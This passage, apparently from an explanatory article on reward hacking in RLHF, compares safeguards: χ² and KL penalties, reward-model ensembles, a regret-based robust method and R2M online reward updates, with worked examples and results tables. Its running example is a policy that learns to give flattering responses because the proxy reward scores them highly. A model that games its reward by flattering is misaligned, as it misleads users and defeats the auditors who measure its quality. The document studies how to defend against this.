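The company can calculate this guarantee if it knows c. In the flattery example, c is 0.81, and the policy with the best guarantee gives 91% good responses and 9% flattering ones. Its average true value is guaranteed to be at least 0.66 and is actually 0.83. The best KL penalty reached only 0.51 because its exponential formula multiplies the share of good responses by some factor and the share of flattering ones by the square of that factor.

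The χ² penalty also limits the rare, extreme hacks that the KL penalty fails to prevent. In the heavy-tailed example, χ² rises from about 10,000 to 100 million as the hacks become rarer and more extreme. In general, a policy can raise its average score by at most √(variance of the score · χ²), so if the variance is finite, a small χ² allows only a small rise.

The weak point is the estimate of c. If an audit of the original responses included no flattering ones, the proxy would match the true reward in every audited case, c would appear to be 1, and the formula would set the penalty to zero. The company needs either an audit large enough to include the rare errors or a deliberately low guess for c, which would give up some improvement. The guarantee also covers only the true reward as the auditors measured it, so it doesn't protect the company if the auditors themselves favor flattering responses.

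### Ensembles and worst-case rewards

Instead of limiting how far the policy moves, developers can make the reward itself more cautious. One way is to fit several reward models and subtract a penalty where they disagree:

cautious score = average score − λ · (variance of the scores)

Subtracting λ times the variance of several reward models' scores from their average helps if the models make different mistakes, but it can favor the worse response when they share one. Suppose five models score an unusual but good response at 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8, and all score a flattering one at 1.1. The good response has the higher average, 1.2, but the variance of its scores is 0.18. With λ = 1, its score falls to 1.02, below the flattering response's 1.1. Adding more models fitted to the same ratings wouldn't change this.

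Another way is to prepare for the worst reward that is still plausible. Standard distributionally robust optimisation chooses the policy with the best worst-case value across all rewards within some distance of the learned one. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) argue that this is too pessimistic. They instead minimise the worst-case regret, which is the gap in value between the chosen policy and the best policy under the same plausible reward.

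Suppose three responses have learned scores of 3, 2 and 0, and the errors in these scores could add up to at most 2 points. Ordinary optimisation always gives the first response. The standard robust method maximises

average score − 2 · (probability of the most likely response)

which leads it to give the first two responses half the time each. The regret method gives the first response 75% of the time and the second 25%. If the learned scores are right, the average true value is 3 for ordinary optimisation, 2.75 for the regret method and 2.5 for the standard robust method. If the first response is really worth only 1 point, the order reverses, with values of 1, 1.25 and 1.5.

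The researchers prove that their method does at least as well as the standard robust method whenever the learned reward ranks all responses correctly. But in that case ordinary optimisation would do best, so the theorem has little relevance to the cases where developers need protection.

For language models, the method adds a training bonus for responses that score well but that the current policy rarely gives. The bonus grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. The experiments used a small language model with 0.5 billion parameters and a proxy reward model that agreed with a larger "gold" reward model on 85.7% of comparisons. The baselines were PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning methods. For each method, the table shows the largest gain in gold reward over the starting policy, averaged over five runs, and the proxy reward at that point.

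| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| Ensemble, average score | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Ensemble, penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Standard robust optimisation | 0.79 | 2.55 |
| Regret method, simple bonus | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Regret method, full version | 1.43 | 2.53 |

Ensembles and standard robust optimisation both did worse than GRPO with no safeguard. Peak gold reward was 21% to 26% lower with the ensembles and 38% lower with standard robust optimisation. The full regret method raised it by 13%, but its simpler version fell below GRPO, so the result depends heavily on the details of the method.

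The ranking may not hold for larger models. The gold reward stands in for people's judgement, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment. The researchers also used the gold model to set some of the method's parameters, and a company without one might choose worse parameters. The company would also have to audit the policy during training to stop at the peak. None of the runs had a KL penalty, the most common safeguard, in the training objective, so they don't show how these methods compare with it.

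### Updating the reward model during training

Another option is to keep retraining the reward model as the policy changes, but retraining it fully at every step takes a lot of compute. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose R2M, which uses less compute because it updates only a small part of the reward model.

R2M gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the numbers inside the policy as it processes a response. At each training step, the policy writes several responses to a prompt and the reward model scores them. R2M treats the highest-scoring response as preferred to the lowest-scoring one and trains the reward model on that pair with the usual Bradley–Terry formula, so it uses no new human judgements. A second term in the training loss widens the gaps between scores, because a policy's responses to the same prompt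 become more alike over time.

The researchers tested it with a reinforcement learning method called RLOO on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses. These are the results for a policy based on LLaMA3-8B.

| Reward model during training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 22.6% |
| Fixed | 30.2% |
| Updated on its own scores, without hidden states | 31.8% |
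| R2M with random noise in place of hidden states | 26.4% |
| R2M | 38.2% |

The noise result suggests that the hidden states contain useful information. On a held-out set of comparisons, the reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. In a separate task, summarising forum posts, R2M raised the win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%. Updating the reward model without hidden states lowered the win rate to 66.9%, so retraining a reward model on its own outputs can make results substantially worse. Huang and colleagues report that R2M requires little extra computation.

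The gains are impressive, but they don't show that R2M can correct an error that the reward model shares with its judges. In the flattery example, a flattering response would get the highest score in its group and an ordinary one the lowest. R2M would then label the flattering response as preferred and train the reward model to favour it more. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other in this way and end up with the same blind spots.

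New human comparisons of the current policy's responses could break that cycle if the raters recognise flattery. They cost more than R2M's automatic labels, but a company could use R2M between rounds of human judgement. If the raters are misled too, the company has to improve the measurement before either kind of update can help.
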